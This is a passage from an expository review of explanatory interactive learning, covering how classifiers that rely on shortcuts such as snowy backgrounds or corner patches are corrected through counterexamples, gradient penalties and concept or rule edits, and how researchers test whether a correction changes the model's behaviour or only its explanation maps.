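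The replacement value matters a good deal. If the copy shows the wolf on neutral grey ground, (1, 0), and the husky has no such copy, the smallest weights are about 0.31 and 0.46, with *b* at 0.69. The original wolf no longer lies on the margin, so the equation above doesn't apply to it, and the husky on snow is still classified as a wolf. Adding a grey copy of the husky brings the weights to 1 and 0. For this reason Teso and Kersting claim only that counterexamples approximate the constraint *w*₂ = 0. For neural networks, which aren't linear, the evidence that the method works is experimental.

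### Penalising the gradient

Counterexamples enlarge the training set, by a factor of six if every image gets five copies. The method that Ross and colleagues introduced leaves the data alone and uses the model's input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The person's corrections go into a mask *A*, in which *A*ₙ𝒹 is 1 if part *d* of example *n* should not matter and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

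−Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *p*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ𝒹 (*A*ₙ𝒹 · ∂/∂*x*ₙ𝒹 Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here *p*ₙₖ is the probability the model gives to class *k* for example *n*, and *y*ₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The left sum is the usual measure of error on the labels. The middle sum grows with the size of the gradient at every masked part, and the right sum keeps the weights θ small. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these last two sums count. An example whose mask is all zeros adds nothing to the middle sum, so examples that nobody has annotated can stay in the training set.

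The classifier that gave a wolf on snow a probability of 0.90 has a weight of 2 for snow and 0.2 for the muzzle. With two classes, the derivative of log *p* + log(1 − *p*) with respect to snow is (1 − 2*p*) · 2, or −1.6, and its square is 2.56. The error on the label is −log 0.90, about 0.11. With λ₁ at 1, training therefore changes the weights almost entirely to reduce the penalty from the person's objection to the snow, and lowering the weight of snow reduces it. The muzzle isn't masked, so it adds nothing to the penalty.

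A model can also avoid the penalty by giving both labels equal probability, because the factor 1 − 2*p* is zero at *p* = 0.5. Ross and colleagues did find that their network performed no better than random guessing when λ₁ was far too large.

Ross and colleagues recommend raising the constant λ₁ until the label error and the gradient penalty are about the same size. They found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. The usual method of trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out examples fails here, because those examples usually contain the same shortcut.

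They also considered training the model to have large gradients where the input is relevant. They decided against it because gradients should be small when an input is far from the decision boundary, even for the features that matter, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients ought to be.

The penalty worked on the data sets the researchers had spoiled. When they applied it to the grey squares in the digit images, test accuracy rose from 55% to the level the same network reached on images without squares. When they applied it to the flower columns in the combined flower and tumour table, the network scored almost the same whether or not the test data included those columns.

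On the colors data, masking the corners made the network switch to the top-row rule. This required annotating about 1,000 images (5% of the data), or only 50 if every small training batch included some annotated images. Across a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of both rules, so a correction can work only partly.

The effect of rejecting a reason depends on what the model has left to use. With everything except the corners masked, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 with no mask. With only the corners masked, it did worse than the network with no mask until it had seen enough examples. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only 4.

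The penalty acts on the model's own behaviour, whereas LIME fits a separate model to imitate it. But a gradient describes only small changes. If the gradient for snow is zero in a particular photograph, removing a little snow wouldn't change the label, but removing all of it still might. Individual pixels also mean little to a person, which makes a mask hard to specify.

Later methods apply the penalty to different quantities. *Right for Better Reasons* replaces input gradients with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if its training data changed. It argues that input gradients treat the model as fixed, and reports faster correction and better explanations. Teso and colleagues list other versions that penalise coarser maps drawn from inside the network, or use scores that account for interactions between parts of the input. Another version uses a ranking loss, designed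 for people whose corrections are partial or not quite right. Teso and colleagues also cite a comparison by Friedrich and colleagues in which no method performed best on every test.

Ross and colleagues also covered the case where no one can say in advance what is wrong. Their program trains a model, masks the parts of the input with the largest gradients, trains another model under that mask, and repeats. On the colors data, it produced a model that used the corners, then one that used the top row, then one that could use neither and had low accuracy. A specialist could pick the sensible model from the set. On the digits with grey squares, one extra round was enough to recover the normal accuracy, but by the last round some models had started using the squares again.

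### Results with simulated corrections

Teso and Kersting compared counterexamples with the gradient penalty on 70,000 images of clothing in ten classes. Each image had a corner patch whose shade gave away the class in training but not in testing, like the squares in Ross's digit images. Accuracy was as follows:

| Correction | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
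| 1 counterexample per image | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 counterexamples per image | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 counterexamples per image | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 89.8% | 85.3% |

One counterexample per image recovered most of the lost accuracy, and five did about as well as the penalty. The counterexamples had an advantage because they were made the same way as the test images, by giving the patch a random shade. The penalty got nearly the same result without them, so it is less likely that the gain came only from training on images like the test images.

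The learner did not choose any queries in this experiment. Every training image got its counterexamples, whatever an explanation of it would have highlighted.

The colors experiment did use the full loop. Teso and Kersting described each image by 300 yes-or-no features of the form "pixel *i* has the same colour as pixel *j*". They chose one of the two rules as the true one and let a program reject any highlighted pixel that the rule didn't involve. They ran the experiment with an L2 SVM, which keeps the sum of the squared weights small, and an L1 SVM, which keeps the sum of their absolute values small.

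L1 and L2 SVMs can weight features differently when several predict the label equally well. Suppose two features always agree. A weight of 1 on one of them gives a sum of squares of 1, while 0.5 on each gives 0.5, so an L2 SVM spreads the weight across both. The sum of absolute values is 1 either way, so the L1 penalty doesn't favor spreading the weight.

To see what each SVM had learned, they split its weights into a part that matches the ideal weights for the corner rule, a part that matches those for the top-row rule, and a remainder. This measures the model directly, whereas checking LIME's highlights would measure only the explanation.

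Corrections hardly changed the L2 SVM, which struggled to learn either rule on its own. The L1 SVM favoured the top-row rule without corrections. It shifted clearly towards the corner rule when corrections supported that rule, and learned the top-row rule faster when they supported that one. LIME's highlights improved along with the weights. The corrections were flawless for both models, and Teso and Kersting conclude that corrections work as long as the model can represent the right concept clearly.

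They also ran CAIPI on the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, after removing headers and footers. Corrections steadily improved the explanations, both on test posts and on the posts the learner selected for feedback. They judged the explanations against a list of relevant words, about a fifth of the vocabulary, chosen by a statistical procedure. Such a procedure can't distinguish words that belong to the subject from words that merely occur with the label, so the list is a weaker standard than a person's judgement.

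In all of these experiments, a program simulated the person giving feedback. It always gave the right label, and its corrections listed exactly the parts that the explanation had wrongly highlighted. The study's only human participants were 17 students, who answered a questionnaire about trust and didn't correct anything. Teso and Kersting acknowledge that real corrections may be incomplete or noisy, especially from non-experts, and suggest giving the counterexamples less weight in training.

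LIME also added noise because it can give different explanations for the same label, so they ran it ten times and kept the parts it picked most often. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, a longer version of the study, Teso and Kersting (2018) warn that a barely trained model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may draw the person's attention to the wrong things. They suggest showing explanations only after some initial rounds.

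### Saying what should count

In CAIPI, a person can reject a feature in the explanation but can't add one that it left out. Someone who sees the snow and one ear highlighted can reject the snow but can't add the muzzle. In *CAIPI in Practice* (Slany, Ott and colleagues, 2022), the person instead outlines the decisive region, including any part the explanation missed. The program cuts this region out, then scales, rotates and shifts it to make counterexamples that contain nothing else. The person also outlines the region when the predicted label is wrong, whereas in the original CAIPI they give feedback on the explanation only when the label is right.

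The researchers tested this on two tasks: telling chest scans from abdominal scans, and pullovers from T-shirts. The learner began with 100 labelled images and asked about another 100. In each round the program made 0, 1, 3 or 5 counterexamples. More counterexamples did not improve accuracy or the overlap between the explanations and the regions the researchers had marked by hand. Correcting wrong predictions as well made no clear difference.

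Slany and colleagues point out that their images had no planted shortcut. Active learning alone reached about 96% on the scans, so there was little left to correct. The shifted organs and garments also looked unlike the test images, which were mostly centred. Chance probably explains some of the differences between settings. Without counterexamples, it shouldn't matter whether the person may correct wrong predictions, yet the best accuracies in the two settings were 96.0% and 96.8% on the scans, and 95.6% and 94.3% on the clothing. Many of the other differences in their results are about this size.

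They also report that CAIPI matched a network trained in the ordinary way on 14,000 scans, which reached 94.7%. But the version without counterexamples matched that network too, so the reduction in labels came from letting the learner choose its images.

The explanations were hard to score. The overlap score is the area shared by the explanation and the hand-marked region, divided by the total area they cover. LIME often highlighted everything except the marked region, which scores zero. Slany and colleagues argue that a person would consider such an explanation perfect, because it still picks out the region.

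Zaidan and colleagues had found a different use for marked evidence in 2007, working with film reviews that recommend or condemn a film. Deleting a phrase that an annotator highlighted as a reason for the label produces a contrast example, and the classifier should be less sure of the label for it than for the full review. If *x*ᵢ is the review, *y*ᵢ its label (+1 or −1) and *v*ᵢⱼ the same review without its *j*th highlighted phrase, the method adds this condition to an ordinary SVM:

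*w* · (*x*ᵢ − *v*ᵢⱼ) · *y*ᵢ ≥ μ(1 − ξᵢⱼ)

The constant μ sets how much more confident the classifier should be on the full review than on the contrast example. The slack ξᵢⱼ lets training violate a condition with a penalty, because annotators make mistakes. A contrast example removes what should matter and requires confidence to fall, whereas a CAIPI counterexample changes what shouldn't matter and requires the label to stay the same.

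This classifier represents a review as a list of the words it contains, so *x*ᵢ − *v*ᵢⱼ leaves only words from the deleted phrase. Dividing the condition by μ puts it in the form an SVM uses for ordinary examples. Each highlighted phrase therefore works like a very short extra review, and a standard SVM program can train on it without modification.

One of the researchers highlighted phrases in 1,800 reviews, about eight or nine in each. With 1,600 training reviews, the contrast examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Accuracy was 91.7% when only half of the reviews had highlighted phrases.

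Most of the annotators who were timed took about twice as long to label and highlight a review as to label it alone, and one took more than four times as long. For most annotators, then, labelling and highlighting 800 reviews takes roughly as long as labelling 1,600. The 800 highlighted reviews gave an accuracy of 89.3% and the 1,600 labelled reviews gave 88.5%, a small difference on a test set of 200 reviews. The case for rationales is stronger once extra labels stop helping, which was beginning to happen at 1,600 reviews.

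Annotators also disagreed about the evidence. Four passages that one annotator highlighted as praise overlapped with passages that another had taken as grounds for calling the review negative. Zaidan and colleagues note that deletion is harder with images. If someone highlights the crossing lines in an "8" to distinguish it from a "0", the lines can't simply be painted white, because the white area would itself be a new feature. The grey patches in CAIPI's copies are also new features.

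Teso and colleagues describe another approach, Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), which rewards a network for responding to the regions a person marks as relevant. Like the other approaches, it needs marks on many inputs.

A much cheaper scheme would ask the person to choose just two maps, one good and one bad. Training could then add the cost

max(0, *d*(*e*, *g*) − *d*(*e*, *b*) + *m*)

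where *e* is the model's map for a training image, *g* the good map, *b* the bad one, *d* a distance between maps, and *m* a margin. The cost is zero once the model's map is closer to the good example than to the bad one by at least *m*. Two choices can guide a whole training run this way, but only if the relevant region is in roughly the same place in every image. That may hold for chest scans. It doesn't hold for wolves, which can stand anywhere in a photograph, and a map copied from one photograph could direct the model to the snow in the next.

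### Corrections to concepts and rules

Any method that works on pixels leaves some objections ambiguous. Teso and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights a red sports car. The model may have responded to the object being a car, a sports car, or red, and a person who rejects the highlighted pixels rejects all three.

In a concept-based model, a network first scores the input on several concepts that people can name, and a simpler part of the model then computes the label from those scores. In Teso and colleagues' illustration, the explanation for a loan applicant might be +0.6 for "high earner", +0.9 for "professional" and −0.2 for "sporty". A person who thinks fitness is irrelevant to a loan can reject the "sporty" concept.

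Several of the methods they list turn such a rejection into an extra training term. Ross's gradient penalty shows how this can work. If *a*𝒸 is the score for concept *c*, and *A*𝒸 is 1 for a rejected concept and 0 otherwise, the term becomes

λ₁ Σ𝒸 (*A*𝒸 · ∂/∂*a*𝒸 Σₖ log *p*ₖ)²

One correction now covers every input for which the concept matters, wherever the concept appears in the image. But the term acts only on the step from concepts to label. If the network learned "wolf's muzzle" from photographs in which every muzzle was above snow, its score for the muzzle may depend on snow. The person could reject "snow" as a concept, see it disappear from the explanation, and still have a classifier that labels a husky on snow as a wolf.

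FIND, a tool for text classifiers that Teso and colleagues also describe, works on features that the network learned by itself. It shows each feature as a cloud of the words that activate it most, and the person can switch off any that have nothing to do with the task. If a spam filter has a feature that responds to words like "love", the person can remove it from every later decision with one click. Switching a feature off removes its influence completely, even if the person was wrong to do so, whereas a gradient penalty only discourages the model from using a feature, so the model can still use it if the correction was mistaken.

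With rules, a person can correct a classifier's answers without changing the model. In work by Daly and colleagues, covered in the same overview, a person edits a rule that approximates the model, for instance by changing an age limit from 26 to 30 or deleting a condition about gender. The system stores the edit as a transformation. When an affected case comes up, the system transforms it, passes it to the old model, and uses the result to decide whether the edit should change the answer. The results get worse once the edited rules differ too much from what the model learned. Another method, FROTE, generates new training examples that obey the edited rules and retrains the model on them, which works better for large changes.

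## Does the model change, or only its explanation?

Training can satisfy a penalty on an attribution map by making the network stop using the snow, or by making it use the snow through a calculation that the map doesn't show. Either way, the next map highlights the muzzle, and the person who rejected the snow has no reason to object again. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to measure both the explanations and the behaviour of the same network. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, most earlier studies mainly checked whether the maps matched the evidence people had marked.

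### One outline, four training objectives

Dembinsky and colleagues built clothing images in which they controlled both the object and the shortcut. The task is to assign each item of clothing to one of ten classes. The shortcut is a corner square, a background or a tint, and it matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images, compared with 10% by chance. One test set keeps the shortcut as reliable as it was in training, and another assigns it at random.

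They trained two kinds of network, a convolutional one (ResNet18) that started from scratch and a transformer (ViT-B/16) pretrained on a large collection of photographs. The simulated correction is the outline of the item, which they knew exactly because they had pasted the item in. Four objectives from earlier work called VisFIS use that outline in different ways.

| Objective | What it adds to training | Acts on |
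|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | A copy showing the item on a plain background, with the same label | Training images |
| Uncertainty | A copy with the item covered, for which the network should give all ten classes equal probability | Training images |
| Invariance | A penalty on the share of the map that falls outside the item | Attribution map |
| Alignment | A penalty on the difference between the map and the outline | Attribution map |

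Training minimises the error on the labels plus λ times the chosen objective. Invariance is closely related to the gradient penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced, and Sufficiency resembles the cut-out counterexamples that Slany and colleagues used. The study also tested all four objectives together.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is accuracy on the test images with a random shortcut. A network that still depends on the square will often be wrong on those images.

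To measure reliance more directly, Dembinsky and colleagues ran each network on stripped-down images. Some show only the item on a plain background, and others show only the shortcut, always matched to a class. If *F* is the accuracy on the items alone and *S* the accuracy on the shortcuts alone, the foreground preference is

Φ = *F* − *S*

Suppose a network labels 40% of the lone items correctly (*F*) and 90% of the lone shortcuts (*S*). Its foreground preference, Φ = *F* − *S*, is −50 points. If *S* then falls to 40% while *F* stays at 40%, Φ rises to 0, although the network recognises clothing no better than before. They therefore read Φ together with the two accuracies. Uncertainty sometimes lowered both *F* and *S*.

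They measured plausibility with Importance Mass, the fraction of a map's total attribution that lies on the item. They computed it for six explanation methods. Three are based on gradients, and the other three (Occlusion, LIME and SHAP) alter parts of the image and record how the output changes.

Their measure of faithfulness checks whether the map ranks pixels in the order in which the label depends on them. The test blanks out 5% of the pixels at a time, starting with those the map scores highest, and notes after each step whether the network still gives its original label. It then repeats this, starting with the lowest-scored pixels. A faithful map should make the label change early in the first run and late in the second. The score is

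Σᵢ (*L*ᵢ − *M*ᵢ) · ((*n* − *i* + 1)/*n*)³

where *n* is the number of steps, *M*ᵢ is 1 if the label survives step *i* of the run that removes the most important pixels first, and *L*ᵢ is the same for the run that removes the least important first. The cube gives early steps most of the weight. With 20 steps, the eleventh counts an eighth as much as the first.

### Better maps, much the same behaviour

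The objectives that change the training images raised average accuracy with a random shortcut by up to 4.8 percentage points. Sufficiency produced the clearest gains, and Uncertainty rarely helped. The objectives that constrain the map raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average but raised Importance Mass by up to 14 points. Sufficiency improved the maps only modestly.

The sufficiency objective worked best on the corner squares and on backgrounds that matched the class 95% of the time. There, the networks also shifted towards the item on the stripped-down images, so the gain in accuracy came with a change in what they relied on. Where the shortcut was weak or absent, none of the objectives made much difference. The benefits did not add up when all four were combined. The transformer started with higher accuracy and had less to gain, but its results followed the same pattern.

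Part of this contrast is built into the design. Invariance penalises the share of the gradient map outside the item, which is 1 minus the map's Importance Mass. It therefore trains the network on almost exactly the quantity that later measures plausibility, so a higher score is weak evidence of anything else. Sufficiency also has an advantage, because the images used to measure *F* look just like its training copies. But it did best on the test images with a random shortcut too, and those have full backgrounds.

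The accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the random-shortcut test images and then reported accuracy on the same images. Someone correcting a real classifier seldom has such a test set. On images where the shortcut still matched the class, the corrected networks often scored the same or worse, since relying on the shortcut still helped there.

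The results from Invariance and Alignment are the worrying ones for a dialogue. A person who sees the map move from the corner to the shirt will probably approve it and stop correcting the network while it still responds to the corner.

### Shortcuts that cover the whole image

None of the objectives dealt reliably with the tint. Sufficiency cuts the item out along its outline and discards everything else, which completely removes a corner square or a telltale background. But a tint also covers the item, so the cut-out shirt keeps its colour and the extra training copy teaches the shortcut again. Penalising attribution outside the outline doesn't solve this either, because a network that relies only on the shirt's colour can have an attribution map that lies entirely on the shirt. Invariance and Alignment came closer to Sufficiency on the tint than elsewhere, mostly because Sufficiency did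 less well.

*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) gives a second example of the problem. It used four existing explanation methods to guide the removal of an artefact from the training data. On horizontal and dotted artefacts, which are more spread out, models corrected with these methods did no better than the uncorrected model. DictXAI, the method the paper introduces, came close to a model trained on clean data. It describes the data as a combination of components from a dictionary, so a pattern spread over many pixels may still be easy to remove as a component.

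The same idea applies to signals recorded over time. A steady hum runs through a whole recording but occupies only a narrow band of frequencies, so a person could reject it by pointing to the band. *Right on Time* (Kraus et al.) accepts feedback on both time-based and frequency-based explanations, and reports that the combination is crucial for handling shortcuts in such data. Whether a correction can work therefore depends partly on whether the explanation uses terms that separate the shortcut from the evidence.

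### Why faithfulness sometimes fell

Dembinsky and colleagues found that maps did not consistently remain faithful after a correction, though they should if the correction changes the model and the map reflects that change. Invariance and Alignment made gradient-based maps more faithful in some settings, and the transformer's maps improved more often, partly because they started from a lower score. In other settings faithfulness fell, even when everything else improved.

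A ResNet18 trained with all four objectives, on images where the corner square matched the class 95% of the time, became more accurate when the square was random. It also relied more on the item, and its maps moved onto the item. But its faithfulness score dropped across the explanation methods. Dembinsky's group suggest that training changed the map more than the network, so the network still responded somewhat to the square but the map no longer showed it. Blanking out the highest-scored pixels would then remove parts of the item while the square continued to support the label.

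Sufficiency could also lower the faithfulness score, although it doesn't involve the map during training. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, it improved accuracy and foreground preference but made all six explanation methods less faithful. Replacing the blanking with random noise led to similar conclusions, so blanking alone doesn't explain the drop.

The score measures how well a map describes the network as it is now. A map that highlights the square can therefore score high if the network relies on the square, even though the square is a bad reason for the label. Someone who wants to change the network needs other information.

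### Inspecting the model with a different explanation method

One way to check whether a correction changed only the explanation map is to produce a new map with a different method. In the clothing experiments, the training signal was a gradient map, and the gains in plausibility carried over well to other gradient-based methods but only weakly to Occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, made this comparison on the digits with grey squares (XIL means explanatory interactive learning). They corrected a small network through one explanation method and inspected it with four. Their wrong-reason score is the percentage of the square's pixels whose values in the explanation map exceed a threshold. Grad-CAM, one of the methods, draws a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients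 along a path from a blank image to the real one.

| Inspected with | Uncorrected | Corrected through input gradients | Corrected through Grad-CAM | Corrected through influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 2.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 15.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 37.7 |
| Test accuracy (%) | 78.9 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 99.1 |

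Each correction helped most with the explanation method it was trained on or a closely related one. LIME still highlighted about a third of the square in all three corrected networks. Training on all three methods at once lowered the scores to 0.0, 3.5, 0.0 and 27.9, with accuracy at 98.3%.

Friedrich and colleagues read the remaining highlights as a sign that the networks still relied on wrong reasons, but the bottom row makes that doubtful. The network corrected through input gradients scored 98.8%, the same as a network that had never seen a square. The squares in the test images have random shades, so the corrected network would make more mistakes if it still used the shade much. LIME's highlights may be wrong, or the remaining influence may be too small to change a label. Friedrich's group also say that the leftover scores cast doubt on the explanation methods.

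Maps can also miss a feature that the model uses. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) shows a Grad-CAM map of an uncorrected digit network with nothing highlighted at the square, although the network's test accuracy made clear that it used the square. A second mapping method is a useful check, but when two maps disagree, only the model's behaviour can show which is right.

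In one study of text, the second opinion was probably correct. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a language model to tell positive from negative film reviews while pushing its attention towards the words in a rationale. Attention is the set of weights by which each layer combines information from different words, and they guided only the top layer. They measured plausibility by how well an explanation method ranked the rationale's words above the others, with 100 for a perfect ranking and 50 for a random one. The score rose from 35.6 to 78.6 for top-layer attention, but only from 59.0 to 64.5 for ALTI, which takes all layers into account. For one version of DecompX, which also takes all layers into account, it went from 58.5 to 58.4.

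The lower layers had hardly changed. They mix information from different words before it reaches the top layer, so the top layer can attend to an approved word and still pick up information from the others. Ferreira and colleagues describe this as hacking the explanation loss.

They could also change the model itself. When they guided attention through all the layers and required the explanation loss to be nearly as low as it could go, a DecompX score rose from 57.5 to 81.3. But the model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on the original reviews and from 91.0 to 89.6 on longer film reviews from another collection. So the models that relied more on the words people consider relevant generalised less well. In this task, the words outside the rationales may carry useful evidence.

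The lightly guided model improved slightly on the longer reviews, from 91.0 to 93.1, mainly because fewer of its 15 training runs turned out badly. Anyone who looked only at top-layer attention and accuracy on new data would have concluded that the rationales had taught the model to use the right words.

### Photographs nobody had doctored

Researchers had planted the shortcut in the digit and clothing images and could remove it. They usually can't remove shortcuts from natural data, and the results there are harder to interpret.

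Friedrich and colleagues tried six correction methods on skin photographs in which coloured patches sometimes appear next to a lesion. They removed the images with patches from the test set. The uncorrected network's accuracy was 88.4% and no method beat that, but several lowered the wrong-reason score. Correction through Grad-CAM reduced this score from 35.2% to 0.9% on Grad-CAM maps and from 63.6% to 34.7% on LIME maps. The researchers take this as evidence that the corrections worked, though the effect could not be seen in the accuracy.

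This result could equally come from a change in the map alone. A more direct test would be to paste a coloured patch beside a lesion and check whether the diagnosis changes. The gradient penalty also revealed a possible shortcut that the researchers had not known about. On one photograph with a red patch, the corrected network's map highlighted the dark corners of the image.

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) tested CAIPI's counterexamples, the gradient penalty, and a combination of the two. The data were 1,830 everyday photographs labelled as showing a man or a woman, with the person's outline as the rationale. With five counterexamples for each image on which the network was already confident and correct, the overlap between the explanation map and the person rose from 0.316 to 0.502,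 but accuracy fell from 74.6% to 66.1%. Only two of the 22 settings improved accuracy, to 75.4% and 74.9%. On the test set of 257 photographs, these gains equal about two photographs and less than one.

The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the surroundings were presumably just as informative. The lower accuracy might mean that the network had given up a shortcut, or that the counterexamples had damaged it. Satriani and colleagues also report fairer errors, because the split between men and women moved from 46:54 to 48:52 in the setting with the best overlap. But the network made a third more mistakes in that setting, so it mislabelled both men and women more often. The outlines included clothing, so no correction could discourage judgements based on clothes.

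In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao (2023) found that, on another set of natural photographs, guiding models with simple boxes around the objects consistently moved attributions onto the objects and off the background. This result is about attribution maps, and the clothing experiments show how much such maps can improve without much change in the model's behaviour.

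*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) is the closest thing to an independent replication. It compares correction methods on synthetic and real images, with little data and a shortcut that almost always matched the class. Methods that use explanations generally did better than those that don't. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds altered copies of images to the training data to break the link between shortcut and label, was the most consistent. This agrees with the clothing experiments, where changing the training images also had more effect than constraining the map.

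### What a simulated correction can show

In most of this work, a program supplied a perfect outline for every training image. These experiments test whether the training signal works. If perfect outlines for 20,000 images can't stop a model from relying on a tint, hand-drawn outlines won't do it with the same method. Even if the method works, people might not notice the problem, mark it accurately, or do so often enough.

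The 2022 comparison by Friedrich and colleagues came somewhat closer to real conditions by using deliberately flawed simulated feedback. On the digits, an incomplete correction marked only half of the square, and an arbitrary one marked a small rectangle that touched neither the square nor the digit. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the uncorrected network.

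| Method | Correct mark | Half the square | Irrelevant rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 |
| Penalty through influence functions | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty (CDEP) | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 |

Marking only half of the square hurt the counterexample method most, because the altered copies still contained the other half. This method also needed many more corrections than the gradient penalty, for which a few dozen were enough. The influence-function method performed very poorly when the mark was meaningless, which matters if people sometimes mark the wrong thing.

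CDEP, which penalises the contribution of a marked region to the output, gained almost as much accuracy from marking an irrelevant rectangle as from marking the correct region. The network's behaviour changed, but not because of the correction's content, and Friedrich's group conclude that the method fails a basic sanity check. Without the irrelevant rectangle as a control, the gain in accuracy would have looked like success.

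Real mistakes won't look like randomly placed rectangles. People may accept a shortcut because it seems sensible, and then all their corrections err in the same direction. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues) reports evidence that low-quality guidance can make a model worse. The simulations also supply a mark whether or not the displayed explanation would have prompted one. In a dialogue, a person who sees a map highlighting the shirt has no reason to mention the corner.

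### Tests of whether a correction took hold

To find out whether only the explanation changed, a tester can alter the rejected feature, keep everything else the same, and count how many labels change, doing this both before and after the correction. For the wolf classifier, the tester would move wolves onto grass and huskies onto snow. Suppose this flips 80 of 100 labels before the correction, and after it the maps highlight muzzles. If changing the ground still flips 78 labels, the correction changed the maps but barely changed how much the model relies on the ground. If it flips 5, the model has largely stopped using the ground. The test doesn't use the maps, so a misleading map can't affect the result.

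Testing the shortcut and the object separately, as in the foreground preference, helps show what replaced the shortcut. A classifier that no longer labels an empty snowfield "wolf" may have learned to recognise wolves, or it may have learned nothing useful. A low score on animals cut out of their backgrounds would suggest the latter, though a network may also do badly on cut-outs just because they look unnatural.

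Editing isn't always possible. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that attribution maps are poor proxies for behaviour and instead tests models on additional data sets that follow the same classification rule. A model that has learned the rule should do well on those too. But a gain on new data is weaker evidence than a flip test, since the film-review model improved on new reviews while relying on mostly the same words. Repeating the training with a meaningless correction, as in the digit comparison, would show how much of the gain comes from the content of the feedback.

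All of these tests work best when someone already knows what the shortcut is. Explanations remain useful for deciding what to test, since nobody would have thought to edit the dark corners of the skin photographs before seeing them highlighted on a map. Images that break the shortcut may also be scarce. Delzer and Bender found that when the validation data contain very few of them, choosing a method's settings becomes unreliable, and a developer may discard a correction that worked or keep one that didn't.

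## Experiments on how people judge and correct reasons

A simulated user inspects every explanation and marks every part that shouldn't matter, but a person who already agrees with the label has little reason to look at the explanation. Researchers have tested whether people notice a bad reason when they already agree with the label, whether they can say what is wrong with it, and how giving feedback affects their trust in the system. Most participants were students or online workers, and most tasks needed no special training.

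### Noticing a bad reason when the rule is known

Seventeen undergraduates in an introductory deep learning course answered Teso and Kersting's questionnaire. They judged a learner that sorted 3 × 3-pixel black-and-white images, and they knew in advance that an image was positive if its two top corners were white. Each student saw three training sessions of five rounds, with the same images, learner's labels and correct labels in every session. The learner got the first three images wrong and the last two right each time.

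The sessions differed only in their explanations. Session 1 had none, while sessions 2 and 3 highlighted the two pixels that most influenced the learner. In session 2, the highlighted pixels were the top corners from the fourth round on. In session 3, the highlights never settled on the corners. After each session, the students answered three yes-or-no questions. The table gives the number who said yes.

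| Session | It learned to classify correctly | It learned the right rule | I want to check 10 more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no explanations | 11 (65%) | 6 (35%) | 14 (82%) |
| 2: explanations reach the rule | 13 (76%) | 11 (65%) | 12 (71%) |
| 3: explanations never reach it | 5 (29%) | 2 (12%) | 7 (41%) |

Session 3 ends with two labels that are right for the wrong reason, and most of the students weren't misled. They also doubted the labels, as only 5 believed that the learner could classify images, compared with 11 who had seen the same labels without explanations. Few students wanted to check more images after session 3, and Teso and Kersting think this was because the students had already made up their minds.

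The task was very easy, since the students knew the rule and only had to compare it with two highlighted pixels out of nine. The three wrong labels at the start also gave them reason to be suspicious, as the two mislabelled photographs did in the wolf study. The difference in results between sessions 1 and 2 was only five students, and every student saw all three sessions and could compare them.

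### Agreement makes people look less

In ordinary decisions, nobody warns people to expect bad reasons from a system. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked online participants to predict whether a university student would graduate or drop out, based on a table of grades, credits, family background and debts. Each participant gave a first answer, saw the system's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation in the form of highlighting, a bar chart or text. The analysis covers 283 people with 15 cases each.

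In the second round of the study, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of the explanations telling participants to choose the option that contradicted both the data and the system's suggestion. Of those who saw this test, 87% failed it. In all of these trials, the system's suggestion matched the participant's own first answer.

The results did not suggest that participants were failing to take the study seriously, since people who gave their final answer within two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds. Spillner and colleagues concluded that people don't read an explanation in detail when it supports what they already think. Consistent with this, participants across all trials spent only 54% as long on the second decision when the system agreed with them as when it disagreed.

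They admit that they hid the instruction too well, and it was in the easiest of the 15 cases. Some participants may also have read it and ignored it as an obvious mistake. Still, someone reviewing a correctly labelled wolf is in the same position as these participants, since the reviewer would have chosen that label anyway. Explanations should get more attention in a system that asks for a verdict on each one, because Spillner's participants had no reason to judge them.

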